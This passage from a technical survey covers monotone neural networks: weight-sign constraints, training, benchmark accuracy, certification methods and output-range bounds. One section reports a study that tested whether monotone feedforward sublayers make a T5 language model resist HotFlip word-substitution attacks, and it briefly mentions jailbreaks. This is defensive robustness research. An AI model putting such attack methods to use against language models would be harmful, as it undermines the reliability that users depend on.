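Sigmoid and threshold units are bounded on both sides, which makes training harder. Researchers therefore looked for ways to use ReLU without the convexity limit. Wang and colleagues mixed ReLU units with reflected ones. Runje and Shankaranarayana divide the units of each layer among three activations:

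- the original one, such as ReLU, which is convex
- its reflection, which is concave, meaning that it curves the other way
- a bounded one made from pieces of both, which for ReLU clips its input to between −1 and 1

The function x³ between −1 and 1 illustrates the benefit of combining activations. A network with non-negative weights and only ReLU units can't follow the left half of the curve, and increasing the number of units from 2 to 32 hardly helps. Combining the activations lets the network fit that half too.

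A single hidden layer of ReLU and reflected ReLU units cannot approximate every monotone function. On any interval, ReLU units are steepest at the right end and reflected ones at the left end, so with one input, the curve's slope cannot exceed the sum of its slopes at the two ends. This rules out an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends, but the bounded activation can form one. Runje and Shankaranarayana's approximation theorem uses only the bounded activation. Daniels and Velikova's proof carries over because this activation approaches a step as its input is scaled up. In Runje and Shankaranarayana's experiments, though, networks made mostly of unbounded units were easier to train and more accurate.

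Sartor and colleagues prove that deeper networks don't need the bounded activation. Three hidden layers and an output layer are enough for any number of inputs, provided that the activations are saturating and level off on alternating sides. For ReLU, we can write out a version of their construction explicitly. Sort the points p₁, …, p_N as before. For each pair i < j, pⱼ exceeds pᵢ in at least one coordinate, so pick one and call it c. Then, for a large K, compute

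aᵢⱼ = ReLU(x_c − (pᵢ)_c)

bᵢ = min(K Σⱼ₍ⱼ>ᵢ₎ aᵢⱼ − 1, 0)

cᵢ = ReLU(K Σⱼ₍ⱼ<ᵢ₎ bⱼ + 1)

and output the sum of (yᵢ − yᵢ₋₁)cᵢ.

The first layer gives aᵢⱼ = 0 at pᵢ and a positive value at pⱼ. Every term in bᵢ is therefore zero at pᵢ, so bᵢ = −1 there. At any later point, at least one term is positive, and K makes it large enough that bᵢ = 0. In the third layer, cᵢ is 1 at pᵢ and later points, where every bₖ with k < i is zero. It is 0 at earlier points, where one of those bₖ is −1. The output at pⱼ is again yⱼ.

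Each unit in the second and third layers tests whether all its inputs are zero. In the second layer, nonzero inputs are positive and raise the sum, so the activation has to be flat at the top. The second layer's outputs are never positive, so nonzero inputs to the third layer lower the sum, and the flat side of the activation has to switch to the bottom.

The same result shows that non-positive weights can be more useful than non-negative ones. We saw earlier that two adjacent layers with non-positive weights are equivalent to two with non-negative weights and the reflected activation between them. A four-layer network with plain ReLU units and non-positive weights is therefore equivalent to one that alternates ReLU with its reflection, so it can approximate any continuous monotone function on a box. The function used above to fit the four points, for example, is also

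ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x₁) − ReLU(1 − x₂)).

Sartor and colleagues leave open whether activations that never level off can do the same. One example is leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope for negative inputs.

### Keeping the signs during training

Training repeatedly changes each weight in the direction that reduces the error, and this can make a non-negative weight negative. There are several ways to prevent it. In the table, v is the number that the training program stores:

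| Method | Weight that the network uses | Factor on the gradient for v |
|---|---|---|
| Resetting after each update | v, with negative values replaced by zero or a small positive number | 1 |
| Absolute value | The absolute value of v | 1 or −1 |
| Squaring | v² | 2v |
| Softplus | log(1 + eᵛ) | 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ) |

Wang and colleagues reset the weights. With squaring, the weight is v², and a weight near zero hardly changes during training because the factor 2v in its gradient is also near zero. Softplus never gives exactly zero, so it can't remove a connection completely. With the last three methods, v can be negative even though the weight is not, so the sign check has to use the weights, not the stored values of v.

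Sartor and colleagues leave the weights unconstrained. In their layers, a positive weight w contributes wσ(x) and a negative one contributes wσ(−x), where x is the value that the layer receives. When x rises, σ(−x) falls or stays the same, so its product with a negative weight rises or stays the same. With ReLU, a weight of 2 gives 2ReLU(x), and a weight of −2 gives −2ReLU(−x) = 2 min(x, 0). The weight's sign thus determines whether the contribution uses ReLU or its reflection, and training can change that sign. Each path through a negative weight is positive because it also contains the −1 that reverses x, so the signs of the stored matrix alone would wrongly suggest that the network is not monotone.

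Standard methods draw initial weights evenly around zero, so positive and negative terms in a sum roughly cancel. Making all the weights positive removes this cancellation. Suppose a layer of 128 sigmoid units, each with a value of 0.5, feeds another layer of the same size and type. With a common initialisation, the weights lie between −0.153 and 0.153, and their absolute values average about 0.077. If those absolute values are used as the weights, each sum is about 128 × 0.5 × 0.077 ≈ 4.9. The slope of the sigmoid there is about 0.007, compared with 0.25 at zero, so very little of the error signal passes back to the earlier layer.

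With ReLU and positive weights, the sums and gradients instead grow from layer to layer. ReLU with non-positive weights can fail completely. If the inputs are positive and the biases start at zero, every unit in the first hidden layer outputs zero and its weights receive no gradient.

Sartor and colleagues measured the average gradient in networks with 128 units per layer, over 20 random initialisations:

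| Network | 4 layers | 10 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Non-negative weights, sigmoid | 0.0019 | 0.00099 |
| Non-negative weights, ReLU | 3.54 | 3,311 |
| Sign-dependent activation, ReLU | 0.010 | 1.259 |

With non-negative weights and ReLU6, which is ReLU capped at 6, all the gradients were zero. With the sign-dependent activation, gradients also grow with depth, but they stay in a range where training works. In a test on the curve x + cos x, the non-negative ReLU network could not fit the curve, as expected, because it can represent only convex functions. The sigmoid network fitted it but learned slowly. The sign-dependent network learned fastest of the three, and almost as well as an unconstrained network.

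### Leaving some inputs unconstrained

Often only some inputs have a known direction. Runje and Shankaranarayana let the first-layer weights on the other inputs take any sign and keep all later weights non-negative. Giving an input z weights of any sign is the same as supplying both z and −z with non-negative weights. Two data points with different values of z are then never ordered, because one has the larger z and the other the larger −z, so the labels only have to respect the order of the constrained inputs among points with the same z. By the four-layer theorems, for any finite data set that meets this condition, there is a network that fits it.

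Runje and Shankaranarayana offer a second design for more complicated inputs. An arbitrary network first turns the unconstrained inputs into a list of features, and each constrained input passes through its own monotone layer. A shared network with non-negative weights then takes the features and the monotone layers' outputs. If we hold the unconstrained inputs fixed, the features are constant, so the output is monotone in every constrained input. The arbitrary network can use attention or layer normalisation, as long as no constrained input enters it.

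Two evaluations give the exact output range only while the unconstrained inputs stay fixed, as with any undetermined input.

### Accuracy on common benchmarks

Sartor and colleagues compared nine methods on five data sets, of which two predict a number and three a class:

- COMPAS: whether a person with a criminal record will reoffend within two years
- Blog Feedback: the number of comments that a blog post will receive in the next 24 hours
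- Loan Defaulter: whether a borrower will default
- Auto MPG: a car's fuel economy
- Heart Disease: whether a patient has heart disease

Besides the designs already described, they included gradient-boosted decision trees (XGBoost), which add up many small trees and can also enforce monotonicity. Deep lattice networks interpolate between values in a learned table. Kim and Lee's 2024 design leaves out some connections, and Nolte and colleagues' 2023 design limits how fast the output can change. The certified networks are the ones that Liu, Han and colleagues trained with a penalty and then verified. Errors are root mean squared for Blog Feedback and mean squared for Auto MPG, so lower is better in those columns:

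| Method | COMPAS (accuracy) | Blog Feedback (error) | Loan Defaulter (accuracy) | Auto MPG (error) | Heart Disease (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Constrained inputs* | *4 of 13* | *8 of 276* | *5 of 28* | *3 of 7* | *2 of 13* |
| XGBoost | 68.5 ± 0.1% | 0.176 ± 0.005 | 63.7 ± 0.1% | – | – |
| Certified networks | 68.8 ± 0.2% | 0.159 ± 0.001 | 65.2 ± 0.1% | – | – |
| Non-negative weights, sigmoid | 69.3 ± 0.1% | 0.154 ± 0.001 | 65.2 ± 0.1% | 10.31 ± 1.86 | 89 ± 1% |
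| Deep lattice networks | 67.9 ± 0.3% | 0.161 ± 0.001 | 65.1 ± 0.2% | 13.34 ± 2.42 | 86 ± 2% |
| Min-max networks | 67.8 ± 0.1% | 0.163 ± 0.001 | 64.9 ± 0.1% | 10.14 ± 1.54 | 75 ± 4% |
| Three activations | 69.2 ± 0.2% | 0.154 ± 0.001 | 65.3 ± 0.1% | 8.37 ± 0.08 | 89 ± 0% |
| Kim and Lee | 69.3 ± 0.9% | 0.150 ± 0.001 | 65.0 ± 0.1% | 7.44 ± 1.20 | 88 ± 4% |
| Nolte and colleagues | 69.3 ± 0.1% | 0.160 ± 0.001 | 65.4 ± 0.1% | 7.58 ± 1.20 | 90 ± 2% |
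| Sign-dependent activation | 69.5 ± 0.1% | 0.149 ± 0.001 | 65.4 ± 0.1% | 7.34 ± 0.46 | 94 ± 1% |

The sign-dependent activation has or ties for the best result in every column, but most of its leads are small. On COMPAS and Loan Defaulter, it beats plain non-negative sigmoid networks by only 0.2 percentage points. The choice of method matters more on Auto MPG and Heart Disease.

The table includes no unconstrained network, so it can't show how much monotonicity worsens the scores. Most of the inputs in every data set are unconstrained, so the scores are also weak evidence about networks that are monotone in all their inputs, which are the ones whose exact output range can be computed from two evaluations.

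Comparisons with older scores depend heavily on how carefully researchers trained the baselines. In 2023, Runje and Shankaranarayana reported 67.3% on COMPAS and 0.168 on Blog Feedback for a non-negative network, against 69.2% and 0.154 for their own. By 2025, the plain non-negative baseline had caught up with their network on both datasets. They also averaged only the best five of ten runs, which makes their results look better and more consistent than they were. Their network's clearest advantage was its size, with 177 parameters on Loan Defaulter against 8,502 for the certified network.

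### The price of the constraint in credit scoring

Credit scoring studies offer more direct measurements, although their final models are boosted trees. In *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, Koklev (2025) trained constrained and unconstrained trees on the same inputs from five public credit data sets and compared their AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. The constraint reduced AUC by between zero and 2.9%, typically by less than 0.2% on large data sets and by around 2–3% on smaller ones with many constrained inputs.

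Tan measured the price of stricter rules on data from 458,913 American Express customers. The score combines how well a model ranks customers with the share of defaults among the 4% that it rates riskiest:

| Inputs to the final model | Score |
|---|---|
| 188 columns, no sign constraints | 0.783 |
| 87 columns, all sign-constrained | about 0.769 |
| 15 summaries, all sign-constrained | about 0.693 |

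The sign constraints account for only part of the first drop, of about 0.014, because 101 columns without a clear direction were also removed. The drop to 15 summaries is much larger, at about 0.090. These summaries were still not fully monotone, because each used the volatility of the customer's history, which can fall when a balance rises. Removing volatility caused a further drop of roughly 0.01.

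When Tan raised one input at a time, the constrained trees' scores never moved against the expected direction, while the unconstrained model's scores did in 9.1% to 15.2% of cases.

Tan also tested three features from the recurrent network described earlier, which learns how to weigh a customer's past. Adding them to the 15 summaries raised the score by 0.004 to 0.005, about 5% of the drop caused by the strictest rule. Adding them to the 188 unconstrained columns made no clear difference, presumably because those columns already contained the same information.

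In the companion study, Tan argues that regulated lenders should compare two monotone models, rather than a constrained model with an unconstrained one, because their existing models are often monotone already. On artificial data, learned features matched hand-made ones in most respects. The learned features had an advantage when exposures went beyond the range of the training data, because the scores of tree models stopped changing there, while a strictly increasing network could still rank the borrowers.

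### Constraining part of a language model

The 2026 study *Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models* tested whether sign constraints make a language model harder to attack. It constrains the feedforward sublayers of T5-small but not attention or normalisation. The baseline is the same model fine-tuned without the constraint.

The main attack, HotFlip, uses gradients to find the words whose replacement would increase the model's error most, and replaces up to five of them. An attack counts as successful if it makes the result more than 10% worse. The quality measure, ROUGE-L, compares a summary's wording with that of a human-written one:

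| Model | Successful attacks | Average degradation | ROUGE-L without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original T5-small | 69% | 21.3% | 26.6 |
| Fine-tuned baseline | 63% | 16.2% | 25.0 |
| Monotone sublayers | 19% | 5.2% | 24.2 |

The paper's headline comparison, a fall from 69% to 19%, uses the original model as its baseline. The fall from 63% to 19% better measures the constraint's effect, because both of those models were fine-tuned. The loss in summary quality is small, and the confidence intervals overlap. On a second data set, ROUGE-L fell from 13.3 to 12.9.

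The constrained model was harder to train. Its softplus weights disrupted what the original model had learned, so it started with a loss of 4.97, compared with 2.94 for the baseline. Training reduced its loss to 2.54 and the baseline's to 2.21.

The robustness result is promising but narrow, because it comes from one small model, 100 test articles and one effective attack. The study's explanation is that non-negative weights combined with saturating activations weaken the gradients that HotFlip relies on. If so, an attack that does not need gradients might succeed more often. The study also tried putting the same few words in front of every article, but this attack raised the loss of all three models by less than 1%. The paper discusses jailbreaks, which get a model to produce forbidden content, but it measured only how well the models summarised news.

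The constraint gives no exact range for the whole model, because a monotone sublayer preserves only the order of its own inputs. As we saw earlier, the output of attention can decrease when its inputs increase, and a monotone sublayer then passes on that decrease. Replacing one word with another also doesn't raise or lower the input in any natural sense.

Two evaluations could still give the exact range of the non-negative network inside one sublayer, if we knew a box that contained its inputs. But those inputs come from attention and normalisation, whose outputs we could usually only enclose, so the result would also be only an enclosure.

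## Establishing monotonicity when the weight signs do not show it

A network that fails the sign check may still be monotone in an input, either everywhere or only on the input box of interest. To prove monotonicity in these cases, we have to use the sizes of the weights and the states of the units as well as the weight signs.

Plotting the output against one input at a time does not prove that a network is monotone. Liu, Han and colleagues trained a network to predict reoffending, then plotted its score as they varied each of four inputs in one person's record. The score moved in the right direction in all four plots. They then found another record with a higher score, even though none of the four inputs was higher and all other inputs were the same. The plots missed this violation because they covered only four lines through one point in the input space.

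### Bounding the slope on a box

The slope of the output in xⱼ is its change per unit of change in xⱼ, with the other inputs fixed. For a ReLU network, we can bound the slope over a whole box in three steps:

1. Use IBP to find limits for the sum that enters each hidden unit.
2. Give each unit a slope interval: [1, 1] if its sum is never negative on the box, [0, 0] if it is never positive, and [0, 1] otherwise.
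3. Work back from the output to the inputs, multiplying by the weights and slope intervals and adding the results. At each step, keep the smallest and largest possible values.

The output is nondecreasing in xⱼ on the box if the final interval for xⱼ has no negative values, and nonincreasing if it has no positive values. This holds even where ReLU has no derivative, because any change in a unit's sum changes its output by that amount times a number in the slope interval. For a sigmoid unit, the slope interval comes from the sigmoid's derivative. If the sum lies between 1 and 2, for example, the slope lies between about 0.105 and 0.197.

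Take the output z = h₁ − h₂ from the earlier sections, with h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − 3x₂ + 1). The sign check leaves it undetermined in both inputs. Its slopes depend on which units are on:

| h₁ | h₂ | Slope in x₁ | Slope in x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 1 | 2 |
| on | off | 2 | −1 |
| off | on | −1 | 3 |
| off | off | 0 | 0 |

When both inputs lie between 0 and 1, each unit can be on or off, so the slope in x₁ lies in 2 × [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 2] and the test is inconclusive. On the half of the box where x₁ is at least 0.5, 2x₁ − x₂ is never negative, so h₁ is always on. The slope in x₁ there lies in 2 − [0, 1] = [1, 2], so z is monotone in x₁ on that half. The slope in x₂ lies in −1 + 3 × [0, 1] = [−1, 2], so the test is still inconclusive for x₂.

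If every unit can switch within the box, this test gives the same answers as the sign labels. It does better when some units stay on or stay off throughout the box, which happens more often in small boxes. It can still fail to establish that an output is monotone, because it treats the units' states as independent. On the box from −1 to 2, it gives the clipping function ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) a slope interval of [−1, 1]. The lower end assumes that the second unit is on while the first is off, which cannot happen. Cutting the box at 0 and testing each part separately shows that the function is nondecreasing.

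### Searching only over the remaining inputs

If f is increasing or decreasing in k of its n inputs on a box, we can fix those k inputs at their limits, as in the two-corner method. We then search only the other n − k inputs for each extreme.

On the half-box above, z is monotone in x₁, so we set x₁ to 0.5 for the minimum and to 1 for the maximum. What remains is a function of x₂ alone, made of straight pieces. Its extremes lie at the ends of the range of x₂ or at a point where a unit switches:

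| x₁ | z at x₂ = 0 | z where h₂ switches off | z at x₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 (x₂ = 1/2) | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 4/3 (x₂ = 2/3) | 1 |

Six evaluations give the exact range, [−0.5, 4/3]. The four corners alone would give [−0.5, 1], which misses the maximum, and IBP gives [−2, 2].

The computation saved grows quickly with the number of inputs removed. With one hidden layer of 100 ReLU units, the output has at most 101 linear pieces if one input is free, 5,051 if two are free and 166,751 if three are free. With ten free inputs, it can have about 19 trillion. In a deep network, finding the extremes can be hard even with only four inputs. The reduction also helps little when few inputs are monotone. In the Blog Feedback data, for example, 268 of the 276 inputs would remain.

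### The slope test in verification tools

*Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) introduced ReluVal, a verifier that computes an enclosure of the outputs. If the enclosure is too wide to decide the question, ReluVal halves the range of one input and tries again on both halves. It also runs the slope test on each box, and when the slope in an input keeps one sign, it replaces that input's range with its two end values, because no value in between can break a limit on the output unless one of the ends does too.

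In the 2018 tests, this step cut the average running time by 16.91% but reduced the average number of successive halvings by less than 0.5%. The slope bounds were more useful for choosing which input to halve. ReluVal picks the input with the largest product of slope and width, which cut the running time by up to 96.04%.

Replacing a range by its ends is valid for a limit on a single output. Many safety properties instead compare outputs, for example by requiring that one manoeuvre never gets the best score. For these properties, and for classifiers with several classes, the slope test must use the difference between two scores.

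*BernBRS* (Albool and Shoukry, 2026) gives a related test for individual units in networks whose activations are polynomials, which can rise and fall. On a given interval, n + 1 Bernstein coefficients, c₀ to cₙ, describe a polynomial of degree n, and the first and last are its values at the two ends. If the coefficients never decrease, neither does the polynomial, because its derivative is a sum of the differences cᵢ₊₁ − cᵢ multiplied by non-negative factors. Its exact range is then [c₀, cₙ].

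The test is sufficient but not necessary. The polynomial 3z³ − 4.5z² + 3z rises throughout the interval from 0 to 1, but it fails the test because its Bernstein coefficients there are 0, 1, 0.5 and 1.5, which drop from 1 to 0.5. If the interval is halved, the coefficients are 0, 0.5, 0.625 and 0.75 on the left and 0.75, 0.875, 1 and 1.5 on the right, so both halves pass. Albool and Shoukry prove that cutting the interval finely enough works for any such activation, provided that the cuts include its turning points and that its second derivative is not zero there.

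BernBRS uses the test to work backwards from a set of outputs to the inputs that produce them. If a unit passes the test, bisection turns limits on its output into limits on the sum that enters it. The test can also extend the sign check to these networks. A unit's label stays the same if its activation rises on the relevant interval, and switches between "rises" and "falls" if its activation falls there. This covers only boxes that keep the unit's sum within that interval.

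### Checking only the combinations that can occur

The slope test fails on some monotone networks because it allows combinations of unit states that no input produces. Liu, Han and colleagues exclude them with a mixed-integer program. In a network with one hidden layer, the slope in xⱼ is

Σₖ vₖWₖⱼzₖ,

where zₖ is 1 if unit k is on and 0 if it is off. Let sₖ be the sum that enters unit k, and let Lₖ and Uₖ be its lower and upper limits on the box. Two inequalities tie zₖ to the input:

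sₖ ≤ Uₖzₖ and sₖ ≥ Lₖ(1 − zₖ).

If zₖ = 1, the second inequality requires sₖ to be at least 0. If zₖ = 0, the first requires sₖ to be at most 0. A solver then minimizes the slope over all inputs in the box. If the minimum is at least 0, the output is monotone in xⱼ. The solver can stop once it finds a lower bound of at least 0, since that already proves monotonicity. For the clipping function on the box from −1 to 2, the minimum slope is 0, because the second unit cannot be on while the first is off.

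An ordinary trained network would often fail this check, so Liu, Han and colleagues combined it with training. They added a penalty for negative slopes, measured at 1,024 random points of the box in each training step. After training, they ran the check. If the network failed, they multiplied the penalty's coefficient by ten and trained again. Passing the check proves monotonicity over the whole box, which the penalty alone cannot do because a slope can be negative between the sampled points.

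In 2020, the check took less than four seconds for a network with 100 hidden units on a computer with 48 cores. Deeper networks were much harder to check because their slopes contain products of on-off variables from different layers, and making the program linear requires a new variable for every path through the hidden units. A network with three hidden layers of 20 units each has 8,000 such paths, and Liu, Han and colleagues reported that the solvers of the time could not finish such a problem in an hour.

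They therefore divided deep networks into blocks of two layers and certified each block separately. If every block is monotone, so is the whole network. But a network can be monotone even though its blocks are not, for example when one block reverses the direction of an effect and a later block reverses it back, so the penalty has to push each block towards monotonicity during training. With one-layer blocks, the method would only check the signs of the weights.

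Another way to exclude impossible combinations is to visit only the possible ones. A ReLU network divides the box into regions and is linear in each. In *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks*, Xu, Vaughan and colleagues (2021) start from the region around one point. For each unit, they reverse the inequality that determines whether it is on or off, then use a linear program to check whether any input satisfies the new set of inequalities. If so, they add the corresponding neighbouring region to the list of regions to visit. The search ends when the list is empty, and they prove that it reaches every region in the box.

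We check monotonicity by reading the sign of the slope in each region, as in the table for z. Because the output is continuous, it is monotone if the slope is at least zero in every region. This works for deep networks without dividing them into blocks. The search can stop at the first region with a negative slope, which shows where the output falls.

The computation needed for traversal depends on the number of regions. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, a network with two inputs and 20 hidden units had 91 regions, far fewer than the roughly one million possible combinations of unit states. Another network, with hidden layers of ten and five units, had 41. Traversal is therefore easy with two inputs, but the counts of linear pieces given earlier show how fast the number of regions can grow as inputs are added. Traversal suits small networks, or small boxes in which few units switch.

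### Correcting the predictions instead of the network

We can also turn a trained network that is not monotone into a monotone function. Sivaraman, Farnadi and colleagues, in *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020), start with a solver that searches for counterexamples. A counterexample is a pair of input points that differ only in one constrained feature, where the point with the higher value of that feature gets the lower output. For ReLU networks, the solver always finds a counterexample if one exists, given enough time.

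Their correction is the upper envelope. At a point x, it returns the largest value the network takes at any point with the same or lower constrained inputs and the other inputs unchanged. Raising a constrained input adds candidate points and removes none, so the largest value cannot fall, and the envelope is monotone even if the network is not. The lower envelope takes the smallest value over points with the same or higher constrained inputs and the other inputs unchanged.

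For example, on the box from 0 to 2, ReLU(x) − 2ReLU(x − 1) rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0. Its upper envelope rises to 1 and stays there, while its lower envelope is 0 everywhere. The choice between them can matter a lot, and Sivaraman and colleagues chose the envelope that fitted the training data better.

With several constrained inputs, the solver has to search over all of them together, because correcting for each input separately and taking the largest result does not always give a monotone function.

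The corrections were often needed. On the Auto MPG data, up to half of the data points had a counterexample, and on one of the four data sets the share reached 98%. But the corrections hardly changed accuracy. With three constrained inputs, the mean squared error on Auto MPG rose from 9.33 to 9.63, a small change compared with the variation between runs. On two classification data sets, the accuracy stayed the same.

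Each prediction now requires a search, which took a few seconds in 2020 and longer for larger networks. Finding the worst counterexample anywhere in the box took 48 minutes for a single constrained input. Correcting one prediction is faster because one point of the pair is already fixed and the solver varies only the constrained inputs.

The envelope does not make output ranges easy to compute. If all inputs are constrained, the upper envelope at the high corner of the box equals the network's maximum over the box, so evaluating it there requires the same search that the two-corner method is meant to avoid. The envelope is useful when the predictions themselves have to be monotone, for example so that a lender can defend its decisions.

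### Certifying smooth activations from a finite number of points

A network with sigmoid or tanh units has no linear regions to list. *A Mathematical Certification for Positivity Conditions in Neural Networks* (Polo-Molina, Alfaya and Portela, 2024) instead uses a limit on how fast the slope can change. Suppose that moving the input by a distance d changes the slope in xⱼ by at most L × d. If the network has a positive slope g at a point p, the slope stays positive at every point closer to p than g/L. For example, if the slope is 0.6 and L = 2, one evaluation is enough to certify that the slope is positive at every point less than 0.3 away.

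If such balls cover the whole box, the output is monotone in xⱼ on it. To check that they do, Polo-Molina and colleagues divide the box into cells, each containing the inputs closest to one of the evaluated points. If the input farthest from the evaluated point in every cell lies inside the ball around that point, the balls cover the box.

The method requires a slope that is positive everywhere. Where the slope is zero, the ball has no size, so the method cannot verify a function that levels off completely. It also excludes ReLU networks, because their slopes jump, which no finite L allows. The method requires a value for L, but computing the smallest valid one is NP-hard, so Polo-Molina and colleagues derive an upper bound from the weights. A bound that is too high is still safe, but it makes the balls smaller, so more points are needed.

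That number can be very large. If the slope is 0.1 everywhere and L = 2, each ball has a radius of 0.05. With one input, ten well-placed points nearly cover the interval from 0 to 1. With ten inputs between 0 and 1, covering the space would take about four trillion balls even if none overlapped. The method is therefore practical only with few inputs or with slopes well above zero.

An appendix to Liu, Han and colleagues' paper extends the mixed-integer method to smooth activations, although Polo-Molina and colleagues describe the method as limited to piecewise linear ones such as ReLU. The extension divides the range of each unit's weighted sum into intervals and bounds the activation's slope on each. More intervals give a tighter bound but add binary variables, so the program takes longer to solve.

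### How hard it is to check monotonicity

A general verifier can check monotonicity if we give it two copies of the network. One copy receives x and the other y, with the constraint that x ≤ y, and the verifier has to prove that f(x) ≤ f(y). Wurm (2025) used this two-copy encoding in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* to show that checking monotonicity is coNP-complete for ReLU networks.

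Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, gives a short proof that it is that hard. For any logical formula of a standard type, Wurm builds a ReLU network g(z) whose output lies between 0 and 1. It is zero everywhere if the formula has no solution, and otherwise it reaches both 0 and 1. Now add an input t between 0 and 1 and let the output be

ReLU(g(z) − t).

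When g(z) is 0, the output is 0 for every t, and when g(z) is positive, the output falls from g(z) to 0 as t rises. The network is therefore monotone in t exactly when the formula has no solution, so a fast check for monotonicity would also determine whether any given formula of this kind has a solution.

In this network, the weight signs show that the output is decreasing in t, which is all that the two-corner method needs. If we add t/2 to the output, the signs no longer show its direction in t. The output now rises with t wherever g(z) is 0. If the formula has a solution, the output also falls from 1 to ½ at an input where g(z) is 1. Deciding whether the output has a fixed direction in t is then just as hard.

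Certifying robustness, which means proving that small changes to an input do not change the decision, is coNP-complete too. Wurm concludes that checking monotonicity is equally hard and that the same solvers apply. This comparison is about worst cases, and actual running times can differ. A robustness check covers a small box around one input, but Liu, Han and colleagues point out that monotonicity usually has to hold on the whole input domain, where many more units can switch.

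For networks with sigmoid-type activations, Wurm classifies the problem as ∀ℝ-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as deciding whether a statement made of polynomial equations and inequalities holds for all real numbers. Most researchers believe that deciding this is harder than any problem in coNP. According to Wurm, this explains why existing checkers either handle only piecewise linear networks or sometimes give no answer.

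### Constraining the weights or certifying afterwards

For a single input box, a full proof of monotonicity is rarely worthwhile. Computing the range directly is about as hard in the worst case, and it works even if the network is not monotone. The slope test takes only about as much computation as a few evaluations of the network, so it makes sense to run it first and fix every input that passes. A proof for the whole domain is worthwhile when someone needs the ranges for many boxes, since each box then takes only two evaluations.

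If the directions are known before training and the network has to be monotone everywhere, constraining the weights is usually the better choice. Wurm calls it reasonable because it replaces a hard search with a property that can be read off the weights. The constraint also keeps every later version of the network monotone, whereas a certificate no longer applies once the network is retrained. The best sign-constrained designs did at least as well as Liu, Han and colleagues' certified networks on the shared benchmarks, so accuracy is not a strong argument against constraining the weights.

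The constraint can still make a network larger or deeper. *On the Depth of Monotone ReLU Neural Networks and ICNNs* (2025) proves that some functions of n inputs need a depth of n in a ReLU network with non-negative weights, but only a depth of 2 if the weights can have any sign. A non-negative ReLU network can represent these functions exactly, unlike the curves that level off in the previous section.

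Certifying monotonicity after training is the only option for a network that cannot be retrained. It also suits cases where the output should be monotone only in a limited region, because a sign constraint would impose the same direction everywhere. Polo-Molina and colleagues have bank regulation in mind, where EU rules require a bank's internal risk models to give plausible and intuitive estimates. A certificate could show that an unconstrained network meets this requirement for the inputs with a known direction. For now, this is realistic mainly for small networks with few inputs, which include many credit models.

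## Bounding a non-monotone network as the difference of two monotone ones

Many networks are not monotone because their output increases with an input in some regions and decreases with it in others. We can still bound the output of such a network if we write it as the difference of two monotone functions and evaluate both at two corners of the input box.

Suppose f = g − h, where g and h are monotone in every input. Let l be the corner of the input box with all the lower limits and u the corner with all the upper limits. For any x in the box, g(x) is at least g(l) and h(x) is at most h(u), so f(x) is at least g(l) − h(u). Swapping the corners gives the upper limit:

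g(l) − h(u) ≤ f(x) ≤ g(u) − h(l).

This enclosure requires g and h at both corners, which takes as much computation as two evaluations of f. It is usually wider than the exact range, because its lower end combines g at l with h at u, and no input is at both corners. Its width is

[g(u) − g(l)] + [h(u) − h(l)],

which adds the rise of g to the rise of h, even though the two partly cancel in f.

Such a difference is the simplest example of a mixed-monotone function, meaning a function we can write as f(x) = d(x, x), where d is increasing in its first argument and decreasing in its second. Here, d(x, y) = g(x) − h(y). For any such d, f(x) lies between d(l, u) and d(u, l). The two-corner method from earlier sections is another special case. If f is increasing in x₁ and decreasing in x₂, we can take d(x, y) = f(x₁, y₂), and these bounds give the exact range.

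Almost every function is mixed-monotone. If the slope of f in each input is never below −L, then f(x) + L(x₁ + … + xₙ) is monotone. Subtracting L(x₁ + … + xₙ), which is also monotone, gives back f. Yang, Mickelin and Ozay (2018), in *On sufficient conditions for mixed monotonicity*, extend this to many functions with unbounded slopes. They warn that such a general property may be of little use for computation because the resulting bounds can be very wide.

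### Two ways to split the tent function

The tent function, 1 − |x − 1|, climbs from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 2. We met it earlier as ReLU(x) − 2ReLU(x − 1), whose two corner values miss the exact range, [0, 1]. Fingerhut and colleagues split it in two ways:

| g(x) | h(x) | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2 max(x − 1, 0) | 0 − 2 = −2 | 2 − 0 = 2 |
| min(x, 1) | max(x − 1, 0) | 0 − 1 = −1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |

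Both enclosures are valid, but [−2, 2] is twice as wide as [−1, 1]. When g(x) = x, g keeps rising after x = 1, so h must rise twice as fast to bring f down. Both g and h contain an extra max(x − 1, 0) compared with the split in the bottom row, and this term cancels in f but not in the enclosure. In general, adding a monotone function k to both g and h leaves f unchanged and widens the enclosure by 2[k(u) − k(l)].

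The two ends of the enclosure add up to f(l) + f(u) for every split, so its midpoint is always the average of the two corner values. For the tent function, this average is 0. Since the enclosure must contain the maximum, 1, it must also extend to −1, and no split can give an enclosure narrower than [−1, 1].

### The narrowest possible enclosure

For other functions, we can find the smallest possible width from the total variation. For each chain of inputs in the box along which no coordinate decreases, we add up the absolute changes in f from each input to the next. The total variation is the supremum of these sums over all such chains.

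Fingerhut and colleagues prove that if f = g − h, with g and h monotone, the resulting enclosure is at least as wide as the total variation of f along any increasing chain of inputs. Between consecutive inputs, neither g nor h falls, so f changes by at most the rise of g plus the rise of h. Over the whole chain, these rises add up to at most the width of the enclosure. The tent function rises by 1 and then falls by 1, so its total variation is 2, which is the width of the enclosure [−1, 1].

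They also prove that some split always reaches this limit. Let V(x) be the total variation of f on the box from l to x, and set

g = (V + f)/2 and h = (V − f)/2.

The difference g − h equals f. Both g and h are monotone because, when x rises, V grows by at least as much as f changes. For the tent function, V(x) = x, so the formulas give g(x) = min(x, 1) and h(x) = max(x − 1, 0).

The choice of split can matter even for simple functions. For x² with x between −1 and 1, the exact range is [0, 1]. Yang and colleagues obtain [−3, 5] from limits on the slope and [−1, 3] from a classical split into V and V − f. The formulas above give [0, 2], whose width equals the function's total variation.

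Even the best split gives a wide enclosure if f changes direction often. One of Fingerhut and colleagues' test functions is

sin x + 0.3 sin 3x + 0.05x

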